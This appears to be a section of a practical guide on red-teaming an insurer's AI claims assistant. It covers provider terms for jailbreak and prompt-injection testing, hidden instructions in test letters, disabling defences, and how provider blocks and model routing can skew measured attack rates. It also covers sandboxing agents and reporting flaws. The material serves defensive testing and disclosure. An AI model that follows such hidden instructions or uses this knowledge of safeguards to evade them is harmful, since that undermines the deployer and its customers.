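Microsoft's note tells customers to avoid uses that affect the terms of someone's insurance. Human review might have made this use acceptable, but that review has just failed. The team accepts that the advice applies to refunds, so it is keeping them off until staff pass a new check. Even then, it won't rely on staff to stop fraud. The team can also argue that a refund of up to 200 euros matters less than a refusal of cover, but Microsoft doesn't say how large an effect has to be before customers should avoid the use. The insurer should ask Microsoft and keep the answer with the signed scope.

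A fraudster has more time than the 44 hours spent on testing, and could send letters for months and try attacks that the testers never thought of. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that even on that newer model, attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones. The team says it put the refund limits in ordinary software because of these risks. If every defence in the model failed, the insurer would lose at most 2,000 euros a day, and each search would still reach only one customer's file. The limits wouldn't stop a letter from making the assistant leave an awkward fact out of its summary, so someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the original letters every month.

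One objection is that the team cut the only test that Microsoft's warning called for, from 120 letters to 80. If the insurer receives 300 difficult letters a month, a failure rate at the new plan's 3.7% bound would mean about 11 harmful summaries a month, compared with seven or eight at the first plan's 2.5% bound. The team says it needed the hours because the refund problem turned out to be worse than expected, but 80 letters still aren't enough. The head of claims could restore the other 40 by approving eight more hours, for a total of 168.

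## Testing within the provider's rules and revising the scope

The insurer's plan to send 60 hostile letters with both document defences switched off is in line with Microsoft's red-teaming guide. But Microsoft treats evading or trying to evade a model's protections as a breach of its acceptable use policy. The testers therefore need to know whether switching off a defence counts as evading it.

### What the terms allow

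It probably doesn't, because Microsoft offers those two defences to customers as optional settings. Microsoft's Security Testing Rules of Engagement, which apply to customers and their contractors, allow much more than that. Microsoft encourages customers to try to bypass system prompts and other restrictions on a model, provided they stay within their own *tenant* (the customer's own part of the cloud) and report any vulnerabilities.

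The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services also lets customers generate normally forbidden content to evaluate their own safety systems, or to test Microsoft's generative AI services within the Rules of Engagement. They may use the results only for internal evaluation and reporting, so the insurer could show a harmful transcript to its head of claims but not to a conference audience.

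It is less clear whether these permissions cover the mandatory safeguards, which can block biosecurity content and the model's raw reasoning. Microsoft's warning about suspension is specifically about these safeguards, and the Rules of Engagement still bind customers to the terms under which they bought the service. A deployer should not test these safeguards unless Microsoft agrees in writing.

Measuring an attack success rate can also conflict with Microsoft's rules. Microsoft tells testers to report a vulnerability immediately and forbids them to use it beyond an initial proof of concept, but to measure a rate, testers have to continue after the first success, often for hundreds of attempts. The restriction makes sense for a vulnerability in Azure itself, where each repetition could endanger other customers, but less so for a hidden instruction that works only on the insurer's assistant.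 The rules don't address that case, so the insurer should ask Microsoft.

Microsoft prohibits testers from attempting denial of service, generating excessive automated traffic, opening other customers' data, or using anyone else's passwords or keys, even leaked ones. The exception for harmful content doesn't override the law.

OpenAI's guidance and terms are harder to reconcile. Its *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their applications, including with prompt injections. But its *Usage policies* (2026), posted on 21 October and effective from 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The policies don't define "unsolicited", so a deployer could argue that OpenAI solicited the tests by recommending them. That argument is fairly strong for tests of the deployer's own instructions, data and tools, but much weaker for hundreds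 of jailbreaks aimed at the model's refusals. OpenAI can grant exceptions to a named partner for a specific use, and may require written terms.

The order form may be the best place for such terms. In the version of OpenAI's services agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, the order form overrides both the agreement and OpenAI's policies if the documents conflict. Under that agreement, customers may not bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". The agreement normally protects each side from claims for indirect losses, but a customer that breaks this restriction loses that protection. A private company's contract may differ, so the company should look for the equivalent clauses before testing.

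Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter than Microsoft's rules. Customers need Anthropic's prior authorisation to bypass its guardrails, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection. The policy allows security research on systems the tester owns, but that exception applies only to the section on breaking into computer systems. Read literally, the policy requires a deployer to get permission even to hide an instruction in its own test letter. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a summary by an outside tracker, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026.

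Anthropic also applies this policy to customers who reach Claude through a cloud platform, so a deployer that uses Claude through Google or Amazon should check both Anthropic's testing terms and the platform's. Anthropic forbids "sustained and needless" abuse of its models, so a tester who plays an angry tenant should record why the test needs the insults.

A request for permission should describe the test closely enough for the provider to recognise the traffic. The insurer might write to Microsoft:

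> We plan to test our claims assistant, which runs GPT-5.4 on Azure, from 2 to 20 November. Our four testers will send about 360 letters containing hidden instructions, at no more than one a minute, from a single test account with invented customers. We will switch off the document shield and Spotlighting for 60 of the letters. We will continue after a successful attack to measure the success rate. We will not try to bypass your biosecurity safeguards. Please confirm that you permit this, and tell us whom to contact if your systems block the account.

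Even when testers have permission, Microsoft reserves the right to stop an attack in progress, whether or not it is part of a valid test.

### What the deployer cannot see

A test of a hosted model also tests components that the deployer can't inspect, some of which respond to an account's history as well as the latest request. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and e-mails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI can also block an individual user if the deployer labels each user's requests with a *safety identifier*, a code that stays the same for that user. It currently can't reverse such a block.

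These blocks can make an application look safer than it is. Suppose a tester plans 200 attacks, four of the first 80 succeed, and OpenAI then blocks the tester's identifier. The other 120 attacks return errors. If the tester counts the errors as failed attacks, the success rate is 2%, but it is 5% among the attacks that reached the model. The tester should report both rates, because the block would also stop a real attacker with one account but not an attacker with fifty.

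If a deployer runs tests in the same OpenAI organisation that serves its customers, a warning triggered by the tests could lead to OpenAI cutting off the live product. A separate test organisation reduces that risk, but the deployer should tell the provider about it so that it doesn't look like an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to create several accounts for that purpose.

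Safeguards can also depend on a setting that the tester has forgotten. According to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products, approved security teams get fewer refusals from some models, but only on requests for which they turn Daybreak on. OpenAI forbids using Daybreak in customer-facing applications, so a team that tests such an application with Daybreak on would see the model accept requests that it might refuse from a customer. A team without special access can have the opposite problem. OpenAI acknowledges in *Trusted access for cyber* that its automated monitors may affect legitimate security work while it adjusts them.

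Routing between models is harder to notice. A service could send short requests to a small model and long ones to a large model, while the deployer sees only one model name. Suppose the small model follows 10% of hidden instructions and the large one follows 1%. If 30% of live letters go to the small model, the overall rate is 3.7%. Testers would measure 10% if they wrote only short letters and 1% if they wrote only long ones.

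The provider may also change the service without telling customers. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers requires it to notify them of an update only if the update materially reduces the service's functionality. An update that makes a model more willing to obey instructions in a document might not require notice. OpenAI can change beta services at any time without notice. Staying on one model version helps, but the checks around the model can still change, and OpenAI says its enforcement criteria may change.

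A good log helps the team to notice these problems:

| Record for every attempt | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Model name requested and model name returned | Routing, or a replacement under the old name |
| Full answer, with errors marked separately from refusals | Whether a filter or the model stopped the attack |
| Time until the first text appears | Extra checks, since OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs them |
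| Account, project, safety identifier and access programme | Blocks, and safeguards that differ from the live product's |
| Request ID, time and time zone | The exact request, if the provider agrees to investigate |
| Saved copies of the instructions and filter settings | Changes by the deployer's own colleagues |

The team can't be sure from the log that nothing has changed, because the provider decides what its service reports. The team should therefore also rerun a fixed set of prompts every week. Under the earlier spot-check rule (60 prompts, with an alarm at four or more failures), a stable 2% failure rate would cause one or two false alarms a year. If the team reruns the set after each alarm and acts only on a second one, it can expect to act on a false alarm about once in 20 years, provided that the runs are independent. It would still have about a 74% chance each week of detecting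 a rise in the failure rate to 10%.

Test records can matter in a legal dispute too. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets conditions for the protection Microsoft gives customers against copyright claims. The customer must have tested its product for output that reproduces other people's material, fixed any significant problem, and kept the report in case of a claim. The customer doesn't have to test Microsoft's services directly.

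### How to contain tests on agents

Testing an agent is riskier than testing a chatbot, because an agent that fails can send an e-mail or delete a file rather than just give a bad answer. Microsoft recommends testing its computer-use tool in an isolated environment, and this precaution is sensible for any agent. Microsoft also advises customers to define which actions the agent may take, which need approval, and where it may operate.

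These precautions protect outsiders as well as the deployer. Suppose a tester hides a password in a document to see whether the agent will use it. If the password is real and belongs to another company, letting the agent try it breaks Microsoft's rules. Anthropic likewise holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, so a deployer can't defend itself by saying that the agent chose the target.

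The insurer's assistant only proposes refunds, so a copy without a link to the payment system is enough. An agent that browses the web needs a more elaborate test environment. The deployer can build it in this order:

1. Block all outgoing connections, then allow only the addresses that the test needs. The model itself needs one, if the provider hosts it.
2. Replace e-mail, payment and customer systems with imitations that record each request and do nothing else.
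3. Give the imitation sites names ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing. An invented company name might belong to a real business.
4. Create new passwords and keys that work only inside the environment.
5. Before the agent starts, have a person try to reach an outside website and send an outside e-mail from the same machine. Both attempts should fail.
6. Give someone a way to stop the agent, and set limits on its running time and number of actions.

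Without the fifth step, the team is relying on a firewall setting that nobody has checked. The step is easy to skip because it doesn't seem to test the agent. Telling the agent not to leave the test environment is no substitute, because the test may be about whether the agent obeys instructions.

Outside tools also complicate testing. For example, an agent may connect to a calendar or a database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to tools. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* requires anyone who tests the risks of these connections to follow the terms of the companies that run the tools. OpenAI's permission doesn't extend to the calendar company's servers. If the deployer can't get that company's permission, it can test an imitation of the tool, but that won't show how the real one handles an attack.

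If a test reaches someone else's data, Microsoft requires the tester to stop immediately, notify its security response centre, delete the data and mention the access in any vulnerability report. The deployer may also have legal duties to tell a regulator or the people affected, so it should decide before testing who will handle these notifications.

### When to reopen the scope

A signed scope describes one configuration, so it needs a list of events that will reopen it and a person who watches for them.

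| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Refusals, injections, summaries and languages, with the old and new versions side by side |
| Model retirement | The same tests, before the old model disappears |
| Changed filter defaults | Harmful and harmless prompts at the live settings, and attacks with optional defences on and off |
| Revised system card | Only tests for risks whose entries on the extraction sheet have changed |
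| New tool | Injection and misuse tests on the complete agent, including attempts to exceed its permissions |
| New data source | Injection through the new documents, disclosure of private data, and harmful questions that the documents could help answer |
| Published incident | The reported attack, adapted to the application and run in an isolated copy |
| Changed terms | None, but the deployer should confirm its permission before the next round |

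If the insurer replaces GPT-5.4, the team should repeat 98 of the original 160 hours of work: injections (44 hours), summaries (20), Polish (16), false refund claims (10), policy advice (4) and weapons safeguards (4). The refund limits and the restriction that keeps each document search to one customer are ordinary software, so the team needs to retest them only if somebody changes them. The team can also reuse the design of its unequal-treatment measurement, but software has to run the comparison on the new model.

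The team has to judge whether a published incident applies to its own system. For example, attackers might have used a calendar invitation to take over another company's assistant. The insurer's assistant has no calendar, but the same instruction might work in a letter. A tester can check that in an hour. If the instruction works, the team should reopen the full injection test.

Unlike an ordinary upgrade, a model's retirement leaves the deployer unable to run new prompts on the old model to check whether the replacement is worse. The team should therefore save the old model's answers to the whole test set, including the harmless prompts, before the provider retires it.

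For example, by autumn 2026 OpenAI had deprecated the preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber that developers use (gpt-5.5-cyber-preview) and scheduled its removal for 1 February 2027. The help page doesn't include the announcement date, so it is unclear how much notice customers received. A team that learned of the removal on 1 November would have 92 days. OpenAI tells customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. Organisations with Daybreak Red, the higher tier of access, are eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval and a verified security set-up. A team that wants GPT-6 Cyber therefore has to allow time for a review and for the possibility that it won't be approved.

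GPT-5.5-Cyber is for internal security work and can't run a customer-facing product, so its retirement may change the model a team attacks with rather than the application it tests. If the replacement finds twice as many weaknesses in the team's software, it may be better at finding them, and the software may be no less secure than before. Before February, the team should run both models against the same frozen copy of the application so that it can compare its later results with its earlier ones.

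### Reporting a flaw to the provider

When an attack succeeds, the deployer first has to find the fault. If the same prompt works on the model without the deployer's instructions and documents, the provider probably needs to know. If it works only with the housing association's booking tool, the association has to fix it. In many cases both should act, because the association can restrict the tool that afternoon, while the provider may need months to make the model more resistant.

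Each provider handles reports differently. Microsoft takes vulnerability reports through its security response centre and may pay for them. OpenAI asks developers to send any safety or security issue to its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks but covers harmful actions by the company's own agents if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. Anthropic provides an e-mail address and a feedback button for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful output, but its policy gives no deadline for a reply.

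A useful report to the provider contains the shortest prompt that reproduces the failure, the number of attempts and successes, the request IDs and the settings. The deployer should remove customers' data before sending the report. The report should describe the harm in the deployer's application, because a provider that sees only an odd sentence in a summary may not realise that the sentence led to a refund.

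In coordinated disclosure, the reporter tells the company privately and gives it time to diagnose and fix the flaw before anyone publishes it. In a 2024 version of its rules on Bugcrowd, a platform for such reports, OpenAI required reporters to keep the details confidential until it authorised their release. It aimed to authorise release within 90 days of receiving a report, but this target did not commit it to fixing the flaw. Until the details are released, other deployers may have the same flaw without knowing it.

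Sinha and colleagues argue that some AI flaws need even longer, because nobody knows how to fix them and more organisations have to coordinate their response. They compare these flaws to Spectre, a class of weaknesses in computer processors that the industry manages by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence. But the argument for secrecy is weaker when no fix is coming, because other deployers could protect themselves at once by removing a permission or requiring approval, if they knew they needed to. A provider could warn them about the route of attack and the precautions to take without publishing the prompt.

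There is little public evidence on how well reporting works. Microsoft's count of its AI security and safety cases shows that people use its channel, but not how many flaws the company fixed, how quickly, or whether it warned other customers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect problems. It argues that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare suppliers that help other industries isolate and correct failures, and that responsibility is spread across many companies, which makes it easy for each to blame another. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't follow actual reports.

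Hopkins and colleagues distinguish stopping a harm from correcting its cause. A deployer can usually stop a harm on its own, by switching off a tool or returning the work to staff, but it may depend on the provider to correct the cause. After the provider announces a fix, the deployer should keep its own restriction in place, then rerun the original attack and several variations. If only the original attack fails, the provider may have blocked one prompt without fixing the underlying weakness.
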